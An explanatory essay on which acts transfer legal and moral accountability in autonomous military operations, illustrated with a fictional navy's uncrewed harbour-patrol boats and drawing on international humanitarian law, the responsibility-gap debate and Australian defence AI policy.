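# Knowing which actions transfer accountability in an autonomous military operation

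## What accountability means in an autonomous military operation, and who takes part

In a military operation, a person is accountable for a decision or an outcome when they must answer for it and bear the consequences, which can range from a reprimand to a criminal trial. Armed forces usually attach accountability to posts and orders. Autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out part of a task without a person directing each step, complicate this because more people shape the result, and some of them finished their work years before the operation. During the operation, people also hand over command, approve plans, switch machines on and take back the controls. These acts all look as though they change who is accountable, but only some do. Telling which ones do requires distinguishing five terms that people often use interchangeably: accountability, responsibility, authority, control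 and delegation.

### One order, five words

A captain tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge until six in the morning and to let no vehicle across without a search. The captain has authority, the recognised right to decide or to give orders. The lieutenant now has a responsibility, the duty to carry out a task. She cannot watch both ends of the bridge, so she puts a sergeant in charge of the northern end and lets him decide which vehicles to turn back. This is delegation, in which she gives another person authority to act and remains accountable for having given it. The private who operates the barrier has almost no authority, but he has control, the practical ability to change what happens. He can stop a vehicle from crossing by keeping the barrier down, even if the captain wants it let through.

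At three o'clock a lorry crosses without a search because the private on guard left the barrier up and fell asleep during his third watch in a row. The private answers for sleeping at his post, and the sergeant answers for the roster. The lieutenant answers for putting the sergeant in charge and for whether she checked on him. The captain answers for sending too few soldiers, if he did. A court might go easier on the private because of the roster, but each of the four answers for a different decision. The captain still has to answer for his part even though he was two kilometres away with a dead radio and had no control at three o'clock.

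At four, a second lieutenant arrives with orders to take over the post, and the first one leaves. If another lorry gets through at five, the new lieutenant has to answer for what he did or failed to do about it. This relief is a transfer of accountability, an act after which a different person must answer for what follows. The first lieutenant still answers for her decisions before four, including any that helped the second lorry through. Her arrangement with the sergeant also gave a job to another soldier, but it did not change who answers for the post.

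Much of the literature uses "responsibility" both for a duty and for answering for how it was carried out. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separates the two. It distinguishes the forward-looking question of what people must do to comply with the law, which concerns responsibility as defined above, from the backward-looking question of under which rules a state or a person answers for a violation, which concerns accountability.

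### What makes a weapon autonomous

A 2023 US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Schraagen examines this much-cited definition in *Bounded Autonomy*, and Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines the operator as a person. A person therefore activates the weapon, and the machine then selects what to strike from a class of targets that people have specified in advance. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the person operating the weapon may therefore not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where. The operator of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, may decide all of this personally.

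None of this requires artificial intelligence. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend warships against incoming threats, date from the 1970s and use no artificial intelligence, but Schraagen shows that they meet the American definition.

In September 2026, states agreed on their own non-binding description through an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Both definitions describe a system that does not need an operator to step in between activation and attack.

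How much the people around a machine can still do after activation varies, and three cases matter for accountability.

A weapon can be designed to detect a possible target and hold fire until a person approves the attack. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". Such a weapon falls outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon because a person must act again after activating it before it can attack.

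A weapon may act under supervision, with a human "on the loop", and fire unless someone stops it. Operators of Phalanx and Goalkeeper set the minimum and maximum speed and angle of approach that mark a threat, then watch in real time and can physically disable the gun. Schraagen considers such weapons autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because the American definition depends on whether the machine selects the targets and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

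A weapon may also act alone. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the Harpy, a munition that circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a preselected signature and then attacks it. They list four reasons why a force might give up real-time control: a radio link that fails or that the enemy jams, the need for silence, events too fast for human reactions, and more machines than people can steer. In their view, the person who launched the Harpy still exercised control, provided they foresaw the situation correctly. This sense of control is broader than the practical ability to change what a system does. In the narrower sense, control over a Harpy ends at launch, but the person remains accountable for the launch and the instructions.

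As a machine becomes more autonomous, the last human decision comes earlier and is often made by someone else. When an operator must approve each shot, the last decision is the operator's "yes" seconds before it. When an operator only supervises, it may be a failure to press a button, which leaves much less trace. When the machine acts alone, the last decision may belong to whoever marked an area on a chart the previous afternoon.

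### Six boats and the people behind them

A fictional navy at war guards a harbour at night with six uncrewed boats. Each boat carries radar, cameras, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, and its software sorts approaching craft into types. A commander on shore runs the patrol. A planner has drawn the patrol zone and written the list of craft that count as targets. Two operators sit at stations, one on the east side of the harbour and one on the west, and talk by radio. Each normally looks after three boats, but either station can take charge of any boat. A software officer decides which version of the software runs on board.

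The boats have three modes. In approval mode the gun stays locked until an operator confirms the target. In supervised mode a warning appears on the operator's screen, and the boat fires ten seconds later unless the operator stops it. In independent mode the boat fires at any craft on the planner's list inside the zone, even when the radio link is down. Only the commander has the authority to change the mode, but the operators control the switch, which is on their consoles.

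A participant is anyone whose act or omission affects the operation. That includes people other than these five, some of whom have never seen the harbour.

| Participant | What he or she decides | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer or developer | What the machine can detect and do, and what an operator can see and stop | Years before |
| Tester | Whether the machine performs well enough, and in which conditions | Before the navy adopts it |
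| Legal reviewer | Whether international law forbids the weapon in some or all circumstances | Before the navy adopts it |
| Purchasing official | Which system to buy, and for what use | Months or years before |
| Officer in charge of software | Which version and settings run on the boats | Before each patrol and at each update |
| Maintainer | Whether each boat is fit to sail | Between patrols |
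| Intelligence analyst | What a detected craft probably is | Before and during the patrol |
| Planner | Where, when and against what the boats may act | Hours or days before |
| Operator | Whether to approve, stop or take over | During the patrol |
| Commander | Whether the patrol goes ahead, in which mode, and when it ends | Before and during the patrol |

Real operations involve more people. Schraagen notes that hundreds of people may spend months choosing targets, and that the public tends to focus on drone pilots and overlook the "customer" who designates the target. Even a single aircraft has a crew in several roles. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that the Reaper, a remotely piloted American drone, has a pilot and a sensor operator who sit together at a ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst connected from elsewhere.

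The list may also change during the operation. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari observes that earlier drafts of the September 2026 description required "functionally integrated" components, while the final wording requires only that they operate together. He argues that in a network of sensors and weapons, one device may detect a target, another confirm it and a third attack, and these roles may change with circumstances. The chair of the expert group maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, it is not always possible to settle in advance what belongs to the weapon system. The same is true of who takes part. If the harbour authority's shore radar starts sending data to the six boats on a foggy night, the civilian who watches that radar becomes a participant, perhaps without anyone telling her.

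### What states agreed in 2019, and what they left open

The states party to the CCW agree that people cannot shift accountability to a machine, even when many people are involved and the machine picks the target. In November 2019, they endorsed eleven guiding principles from their expert group. According to principle (b), in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons under international law, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles are not a treaty, and the expert group affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions. Still, Bo and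 colleagues call it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility.

Principle (b) rules out holding the boat accountable, but it doesn't determine which human is. Suppose that at ten past two, boat 4 kills a fisherman. The planner had drawn the zone across a channel that fishing boats use. The software officer had installed a new version that afternoon that mistakes small trawlers for attack craft. The east operator was just passing the boat to the west operator. The commander had chosen supervised mode. An inquiry could blame any one of these five people, or all of them, and respect principle (b) in every case.

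Principle (d) helps less than it seems to because, as Bo and colleagues found, it remains unclear what a responsible chain looks like for an autonomous weapon. It is also unsettled how legal duties divide among many people, and when the law places them on the commander alone. Command responsibility, a commander's legal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, covers only part of the problem. A state can be held responsible for a breach by any of its agents, but a war crimes trial needs a particular person with the required intent or knowledge, and lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough. The state might therefore be responsible for the fisherman's death even if no individual is convicted. Bo and colleagues recommend that states work out "who should do what, when and where".

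Diplomats have not done that yet. Article 36 (2019), a campaigning organisation, judged the neighbouring principle on human-machine interaction useful only as a placeholder for more substantial work. Stop Killer Robots (2026), another campaign, welcomed a March 2026 draft that still ruled out any transfer of responsibility and accountability to machines. The expert group's chair told delegates that the text agreed that September contains measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that late changes removed its references to design and development and to traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has reason to stress the losses. Even so, these losses make it harder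 to place designers, and the evidence that would lead back to them, in the chain of accountability.

Some governments want to decide this for themselves. Russia's delegate, in the same United Nations transcript, argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the review conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. For now, a navy has to use its own country's law, policy and orders to determine who is accountable for boat 4.

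### What shared understanding requires

Suppose the navy settles part of the question by ruling that an operator who accepts a boat is accountable for supervising it from that moment. The patrol has a shared understanding of who is accountable for supervision when each participant knows the rule, knows which operator has accepted which boat, and knows that the others know both.

Each condition can fail while the other two seem to hold. The east operator may believe that the rule applies only at the end of a watch, so the two operators draw opposite conclusions from the same screen. Or both operators may know the rule, but the west operator has pressed "accept" for boat 4 and thinks it was boat 5.

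The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Say the west operator has accepted boat 4, and the east operator has seen this on his screen and turned to his other boats. Both know the rule and who has the boat, but she cannot tell whether he has noticed that she accepted it. When a trawler comes near and the ten-second warning starts, she thinks he may still be dealing with it and hesitates, so nobody presses stop. If he had said "you have boat 4" over the radio and she had confirmed it, she would have had no reason to wait. A spoken message and reply are usually enough for two people at consoles, although in principle one could go on asking whether he knows that she knows that he knows.

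A crew does not need to share everything in this way. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe "distributed situation awareness", in which each member of a team such as the Reaper's knows only part of what is going on, but the team as a whole has the complete picture. That works for radar tracks and camera images, because the person who needs a piece can get it from the person who has it. It works badly for accountability, because an operator who wrongly believes that a boat is someone else's concern has no reason to ask. Unlike the designer, whose work ended years ago, the two operators and the commander therefore all need to know who is accountable for boat 4 at ten past two.

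## Deciding which actions shift accountability

By ten past two, the people on the harbour patrol have done several things that might affect who is accountable for boat 4. A new commander took over at midnight. A staff officer approved the planner's list of targets, the west operator pressed "accept", and a technician switched the boat on. No treaty lists which of these acts shift accountability, but international law attaches duties to particular roles. Those duties, together with the definitions of delegation and transfer, are enough to sort most acts into four groups.

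### Four things an act can do

Relief of command is the clearest example of an act that transfers accountability, as with the two lieutenants at the bridge. The officer who takes over the patrol at midnight has to answer even for leaving the boats in the mode the previous commander chose. Formal acceptance of a capability works the same way over a longer period. Once a navy official signs for six boats from the builder, the official has to answer for whether they are fit for use in a harbour, while the builder still answers for any defects it left in them. Both acts happen at a moment that people can identify afterwards. If nobody can identify that moment, it is safer to assume that no transfer took place.

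Other acts, such as approving a target, make another person accountable without releasing anyone. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that the chain of decisions behind an attack has "as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain". An intelligence service is accountable for unreliable information. The people who plan or decide on the attack are accountable if they had reliable information and still decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. So the staff officer who approves the target list and the planner who wrote it are both accountable. Accepting a task also adds a person. An operator who takes charge of three boats at the east station becomes accountable for watching them, while the commander remains accountable for the patrol.

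Delegation transfers only authority. Suppose the commander lets the east operator decide when to call a damaged boat home. The commander remains accountable for the arrangement, including the limits on the operator's authority, just as the lieutenant did when she put the sergeant in charge. The operator usually becomes accountable too, because he accepts the task that comes with the authority. But acceptance is a separate act. If he has not read the message giving him the authority, he formally has it but has not become accountable for the damaged boat.

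The remaining acts don't move accountability, although they can feel important. Activating a machine carries out a decision that someone has already made. The technician who switches on boat 4 answers for his own workmanship, but the commander answers for the decision to send the boat out, whoever switches it on. Following a machine's advice doesn't move accountability either. If the software labels a radar contact as an attack craft and the operator confirms the target, his confirmation makes him answerable for that attack. He would be just as answerable if a colleague had suggested the target or he had identified it himself on camera.

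An act transfers accountability only if someone new has to answer for the patrol, or for an attack, and another person no longer has to answer for what happens from then on. If nobody new has to answer, the act passed on authority at most. This test helps when an act is hard to classify.

A navy can change some of these results by order. Under the rule that an operator who accepts a boat is accountable for supervising it, pressing the button to accept transfers only that duty. But no order can make a boat accountable or release commanders from their duties under international law.

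### The duties behind the sorting

Many of those duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if they can expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Because the wording covers both planners and deciders, anyone who approves an attack is added to the people who bear these duties. A staff officer who signs the list unread is still part of the decision and has failed in his own duty to verify.

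Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not specify who must do this. The natural reading is that the duty falls on whoever can still stop the attack, which for a boat in supervised mode means the operator as well as the commander.

The duty to verify is one of diligence, so an honest mistake doesn't necessarily breach it. But a commander in doubt must seek more information, and Quéguiner considers an attack on mere suspicion a violation. He also notes that the detailed list in Article 57 concerns the protection of civilians on land. For operations at sea, the article requires only "all reasonable precautions", and customary law, which grows out of the practice of states, supplies more detailed rules. The Article 57 list is a good starting point for a navy's patrol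 orders, but the navy's lawyers still need to check the customary rules.

Articles 86 and 87 explain why a person who delegates remains accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, publishes the treaty texts. Under the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The article also obliges states to act against breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". Article 87, summarised in the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* (2021), requires commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

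The person who gives an unlawful order becomes accountable, and the person who obeys it usually remains accountable too. Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), excuses a subordinate only if the law obliged him to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

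The defence of superior orders covers orders from a government or from a military or civilian superior. A software recommendation comes from neither, so an operator who relies on one to confirm a false target cannot plead superior orders. He may have a defence under Article 32, which excludes criminal liability for a mistake of fact if the mistake means that he lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly took a trawler for an attack craft because the label was wrong might be acquitted on that ground. An acquittal would rest on what he believed and would not mean that the software had made the decision for him.

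The state remains accountable throughout. Under the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. No relief of command or signature within the navy changes that. Lawyers call this form of accountability state responsibility, and it also covers omissions. Bo and colleagues explain that a private software company's conduct counts as the state's own only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. But a state that buys the company's weapon without a sufficient legal review is responsible for that failure. A state that gives the boats to an ally may also remain accountable if it knew that the ally would use them to break the law.

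### Command responsibility and a subordinate that cannot commit a crime

Command responsibility, in which "responsibility" again means accountability, took shape in the trials after the Second World War. As the ICRC summarises it, the doctrine has three elements:

- The accused is a superior with authority over a subordinate.
- The superior knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit a crime or was committing one.
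- The superior was able to prevent the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

International tribunals look at effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent and punish, so a person can count as a superior without formal rank over the offender. The prosecution does not have to show that the superior's failure directly caused the crime. The doctrine requires commanders to take only the steps within their power, so they are not liable for everything that goes wrong under them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different tests of knowledge for military and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he "should have known" of the crimes, whereas a civilian superior must have known or have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. That difference could matter for a civilian official who runs the boat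 programme.

The doctrine is easy to apply to people. Suppose the west operator tells colleagues that she means to fire on fishermen, and the commander hears of it but leaves her at the console. If she then fires on them, she has committed a war crime, and the commander may be guilty as well.

If boat 4 replaces the west operator, the elements of command responsibility are no longer met. Bo and colleagues report one view that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles the relationship with a human subordinate. The opposing view, which seems right, is that the doctrine requires a crime for the superior to prevent or punish, and a crime requires intent or knowledge. A boat has neither, and punishing it would achieve nothing. If boat 4 kills a fisherman because its software misclassified his trawler, and no human subordinate committed a crime, command responsibility does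 not apply. A prosecutor could still charge the commander directly for launching the attack, but would then have to prove the commander's own intent or knowledge, and could not rely on the lower "should have known" threshold that made the doctrine attractive for these weapons.

Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Bo and colleagues cite, try to save the doctrine by arguing that a commander keeps effective control of an autonomous weapon by monitoring it constantly in real time, with the ability to adjust its instructions and abort its operation. A commander might have that control over the boats in supervised mode, but would not in independent mode with the radio link down. A commander could therefore escape liability by choosing the mode with the least supervision, which would defeat the doctrine's purpose. It makes more sense to ask whether the commander has effective control over the planner, the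 software officer and the two operators. If one of them uses a boat to commit a crime, the doctrine applies as it always has.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, uses the doctrine differently, as a standard for design. Under this standard, a force should build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can understand its capabilities and limits, explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate the causes of any unexpected behavior. Commanders need these abilities to answer for an autonomous boat, whether or not it counts as a subordinate.

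### The doubtful acts

Silence counts as consent when a machine goes ahead unless somebody objects. In automatic mode, as Miller describes it, the American Patriot air defence system selects and engages targets unless the operator aborts the launch. The harbour boats work the same way in supervised mode. By choosing that mode, the commander makes silence count as consent and is accountable for that choice. The operator is also accountable for her silence only if she had accepted the boat, the warning reached her, and she had the time and information to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, make a similar point about control in general, that a person may be able to press a button yet lack the information or options to make a real decision. If two warnings appear at once and the operator deals with one, her silence on the other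 is not consent, and an investigator should ask who assigned her three boats and only ten seconds to respond.

An operator can fail to intervene even when there has been no warning to answer and no agreed rule on silence. For example, Boat 4 is in independent mode, its radio link happens to be working, and the east operator sees fishing nets on the craft it is approaching but does nothing. He seems to have a duty to cancel or suspend the attack, but whether he has committed a crime is much less clear. Bo and colleagues found no settled answer on whether failing to override or abort an autonomous weapon amounts to carrying out an unlawful attack. Some national laws treat such omissions as crimes, but the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because its negotiators could not agree on one. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a prosecutor may use the failure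 as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

A navy can settle part of this itself by writing a duty to intervene into the operators' orders. An operator who then watches and does nothing has breached an order, so the navy can discipline him even if no court convicts him. The order would also help establish the "duty to do so" that Article 86 requires.

A person who overrides the machine also becomes accountable for the outcome. If the east operator stops boat 4 from firing and an attack craft gets through to a tanker, he has to answer for that decision, though he may have had a very good reason for it. Civil aviation already has rules for when to override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision avoidance systems that steer aircraft apart in a split-second emergency. Pilots defer to the system by default but can override it, and should do so in certain cases, such as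 when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding his own.

Van den Hoven adds that pilots must check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision is answerable for skipping it. The pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so the fault may be theirs. Designers have to make the check possible without undue difficulty. On the patrol, if the stop button for boat 4 turns out to be dead at ten past two, the person to ask is whoever was supposed to test it at the start of the watch.

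Changing a setting can be trivial or can amount to planning an attack. Dimming a screen affects nobody's accountability. Lowering the speed at which a craft counts as a threat, so that slow trawlers qualify, changes what the boats may attack, and whoever does it becomes one of "those who plan or decide", largely regardless of job title. Bo and colleagues observe that commanders may adapt a weapon's parameters during deployment, which blurs the line between developers and users. They also observe that a developer who helps set the targeting parameters may share liability, depending on their place in the chain of command. A workable rule is to treat a change as a targeting decision if it affects what, where or when the machine may attack, or what a person can see and stop.

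The mode switch is a special case because the operators control it but only the commander has authority over it. If an operator changes the mode on the commander's order, nobody new becomes accountable for that choice, although a manifestly unlawful order does not excuse the operator. An operator who changes the mode without an order is accountable for the change and for acting without authority.

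The officer who decides to install an update becomes one of the people accountable, and the update also makes earlier work less safe to rely on. Bo and colleagues write that people who use a weapon may normally assume that those before them acted in good faith, for instance that the developers followed the standards for testing and that the manual is sound. After an update, that assumption rests on tests and a legal review of an older version. Someone has to decide whether the old approvals still cover the new software, and that person is accountable for the decision, not the technician who only loads the file.

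Declining to install an update can shift accountability just as much. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander may be negligent if he fails to install an available update that he knows would make the weapon more accurate. Updates can also affect the developer's accountability. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, so a court could more easily link a crime to a developer who writes an update during the war than to one who finished years before it. But under the Rome Statute the prosecution would have to prove that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which is hard to do.

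### Whether anyone can fairly answer for a machine's mistake

Sorting acts in this way assumes that some person made a decision they can fairly be held accountable for. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. The people who build and operate a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do after it has learned from experience, so they lack the control that fair blame requires. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine either. On this argument, a machine can cause harm for which no person can fairly be held accountable, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

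Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He held that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and he considered the programmers, the commander and the machine. He argued that blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander sends the weapon into battle but does not control which target it picks. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.

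A person can be accountable for an attack that nobody could predict if they chose to send an unpredictable machine into a harbour full of fishing boats. Bo and colleagues explain how that person's legal liability depends on what they could foresee. A commander who foresaw the risk to civilians and went ahead anyway was reckless. The ICRC and international tribunals accept recklessness as enough for a war crime under Additional Protocol I, but many scholars think that the Rome Statute excludes it. A commander who failed to foresee a risk that a careful person would have seen was negligent. Neither treaty makes a negligent attack a war crime, although some countries punish it under their own criminal or disciplinary law. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, no individual is criminally liable.

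So there is a sizeable gap in criminal law. The gap is much narrower if accountability also includes discipline and the state's own liability. Sparrow could fairly reply that a reprimand for careless deployment is an inadequate response to a killing. But his argument depends on there being no accountability at all, which is true of fewer cases than he supposed.

Some writers deny that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, arguing that the chain of command already covers them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by the legal scholar Roorda, which relies on NATO's procedures for selecting and approving targets. Roorda argues that commanders who follow these procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that using it elsewhere is a culpable decision investigators can find. Miller reaches a similar conclusion by noting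 that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger. They control the operation as a whole, and their duties to train their forces, investigate incidents and correct what went wrong still apply when a machine does something unforeseen.

This reply depends on a commander who understands the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, wrote that before using one, a general would have to consider, among other things, its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure that requires a general to weigh all of this cannot ensure that he or she is able to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point to evidence that relying on computers can weaken people's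 sense of responsibility for their decisions. Miller's duties to investigate and correct are real, but they do more to make a commander answerable for a second incident than for the first.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more demanding reply, the tracing condition. It starts from an ordinary intuition about drunk drivers. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too drunk to be in control, but we trace his responsibility back to the moment when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. For a machine, tracing has to work across many people. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must satisfy both parts of the condition:

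- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame him or her for those effects because of the role he or she occupies.

Both parts have to be true of the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone acts in good faith but nobody meets both. The programmers know the machine's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the machine. This account of the gap is more useful than Sparrow's because it points to something the navy can fix before the patrol sails, through training or a change of roles.

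The condition has weaknesses as a guide to who is accountable. One qualifying person anywhere in the chain is enough to satisfy it. A designer who fully understands the boats and accepts her role would satisfy it for boat 4, even if she had no authority to call the boat home. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do want someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm, but neither part of their definition mentions authority. "In a position to understand" is also vague. A commander who paid no attention during the training course was in a position to understand the boats, but the parties to an inquiry would dispute whether that is enough. When no one meets the condition, it reveals a gap but doesn't identify who should fill it.

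### When authority and accountability come apart

Like the designer who can't call the boat home, people are often accountable for things they have no authority to change, while others who have that authority aren't held accountable for using it. The commander answers for the patrol but may have no right to refuse a new version of the software. The official ashore who ordered the new version may be outside the patrol's chain of command and never hear what it did. The operator answers for pressing stop within ten seconds, a limit a designer chose years ago.

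If a navy declares the commander accountable for everything, it may close the gap only on paper. Command responsibility requires only measures within a superior's power, and it covers only subordinates under the superior's effective control. If the software official is not the commander's subordinate and the commander could not refuse the update, a court may well find that the commander could have done nothing. The navy would then have named an accountable person whom no court would convict, and left the official who made the decision out of the chain. The opposite danger is that people blame the operator because he was nearest.

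The navy can usually shift either authority or accountability to match the other. It can give the commander the right to refuse an update before a patrol, or it can make the software official answer for the effects of an update during the patrol. Miller's three abilities (to understand the weapon, to limit where and when it operates, and to investigate it) are a reasonable minimum for anyone who must answer for an autonomous weapon. A commander who lacks any of them should say so before accepting the patrol.

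Some mismatch is unavoidable because delegation deliberately creates it. That is fair as long as the commander can check on the delegate and take the authority back. When a boat is in independent mode and out of radio contact, the commander can do neither until it returns, so the only control is the limits set before it leaves.

### The acts of the harbour patrol, sorted

The entries below assume that the navy has adopted the rule on accepting boats and a standing order to intervene.

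| Act | Effect | Who answers, and for what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new commander relieves the old one at midnight | Transfers accountability | The new commander for the patrol from midnight; the old one for earlier decisions |
| A navy official formally accepts the six boats | Transfers accountability | The official for their fitness for use; the builder for defects it left in them |
| The west operator accepts boat 4 from the east operator | Transfers accountability for supervision only | The west operator for supervising boat 4; the commander still for the patrol |
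| A staff officer approves the target list | Adds a person | The staff officer and the planner, each for verifying the targets |
| An operator takes charge of three boats at the start of a watch | Adds a person | The operator for watching them; the commander still for the patrol |
| An operator confirms a target in approval mode | Adds a person | The operator for that attack, along with those who planned it |
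| The commander lets an operator decide when to call a damaged boat home | Passes on authority only | The commander for the choice of person and the limits; the operator too, once he accepts the task |
| A technician switches on boat 4 | Moves none | The commander for sending it out; the technician for his workmanship |
| An operator relies on the software's label for a craft | Moves none | The operator for whatever he then decides |
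| An operator stays silent during a ten-second warning | Adds a person if she had accepted the boat, saw the warning and had time to decide | The operator for the silence; the commander for choosing supervised mode |
| An operator sees nets on a craft and does not intervene | Adds a person if he was able to stop the boat | The operator for breaching the order; criminal liability is unsettled |
| An operator stops a boat from firing | Adds a person | The operator for stopping it; the commander still for the patrol |
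| An operator changes the mode without an order | Adds a person | The operator for the change; the commander if he or she could have noticed and corrected it |
| The planner lowers the speed that marks a threat | Adds a person if someone else set the original speed | The planner for every kind of craft that now qualifies |
| The software officer decides to install a new version | Adds a person, and puts earlier approvals in doubt | The software officer for the decision; whoever rules that the old tests still apply, for that ruling |

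## Recording who is accountable from purchase to withdrawal

To find out who was accountable for boat 4, an inquiry has to know who held each post at ten past two. It also has to know who held the relevant posts when the navy bought the boats, tested them and last changed their software, and some of those people will have moved to other jobs. An accountability record is a document that states who is accountable for what, from when, and which act changes that. A navy usually already has the information for one in contracts, test reports, appointment letters and watch logs. But different offices keep these papers for different reasons, and often nobody has the job of reconciling them.

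### Australia's Accountable Officer

Australia's rules link the documents through one named person. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) apply to AI in weapons and in office work, from research to decommissioning. They require an identifiable official to be "specifically accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions". This Accountable Officer is whoever is accountable for the capability at its current life-cycle stage. The policy's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who run programmes rather than serve on watch.

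Suppose the six harbour boats were Australian. The Accountable Officer might be the design authority while the navy was buying them, and a capability manager once they entered service. Officials must document that change so an inquiry can find the date accountability passed.

Before the change, the outgoing officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the successor. The briefing has to cover the control model, which describes how people and the machine interact and how people keep control throughout an operation. For the boats, that would include the three modes, the ten-second warning and what a boat does when its radio link fails. The briefing must come before the signature. If the new officer signs on Monday and learns on Thursday that the software confuses small trawlers with attack craft, she has been accountable for three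 days for a risk nobody had told her about. The policy does not state whether she may refuse to sign. A navy that copies it should at least let her record an objection.

Accountable Officers may delegate authority and responsibilities down the chain of command, under the law that governs Australian public bodies. They must document the delegation, which does not change their own accountability.

Officials remain accountable for their decisions and contributions after they leave a post, so no one can escape accountability for a defect by handing over the file. If the design authority knew about the trawlers and left them out of the briefing, he is still accountable for the omission years later, while the capability manager answers for whether she should have found the problem herself. At any moment, one official is accountable for the capability in its current state, while many others remain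 accountable for their own work on it.

The policy uses "responsibility" inconsistently. In the passage on Accountable Officers, officials must document a "transfer of accountability", and delegating "responsibility" leaves accountability where it was. In the passage on risk controls, the briefing must take place before "transferring responsibility to another Accountable Officer". This almost certainly means a transfer of accountability, because the recipient is another Accountable Officer and the policy describes only one such officer for each stage. But an official who skipped the briefing might argue at an inquiry that, read literally, the policy requires it when an officer passes on a task and not when accountability moves. An accountability record avoids this ambiguity by using "accountability" for what moves between Accountable Officers and "responsibility" only for tasks.

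These rules only partly cover contractors and operational commanders. The policy applies to defence officials, so it does not personally bind a programmer at the company that built the boats, and the navy has to deal with the company through the contract. The policy also deals with the capability over its whole life and contains little about individual operations. It does not mention the commander who takes over a patrol at midnight. A capability manager in the capital may be accountable for boat 4 as equipment without knowing that it sailed that night, so the patrol needs further entries of its own.

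### The objection from systems that learn in the field

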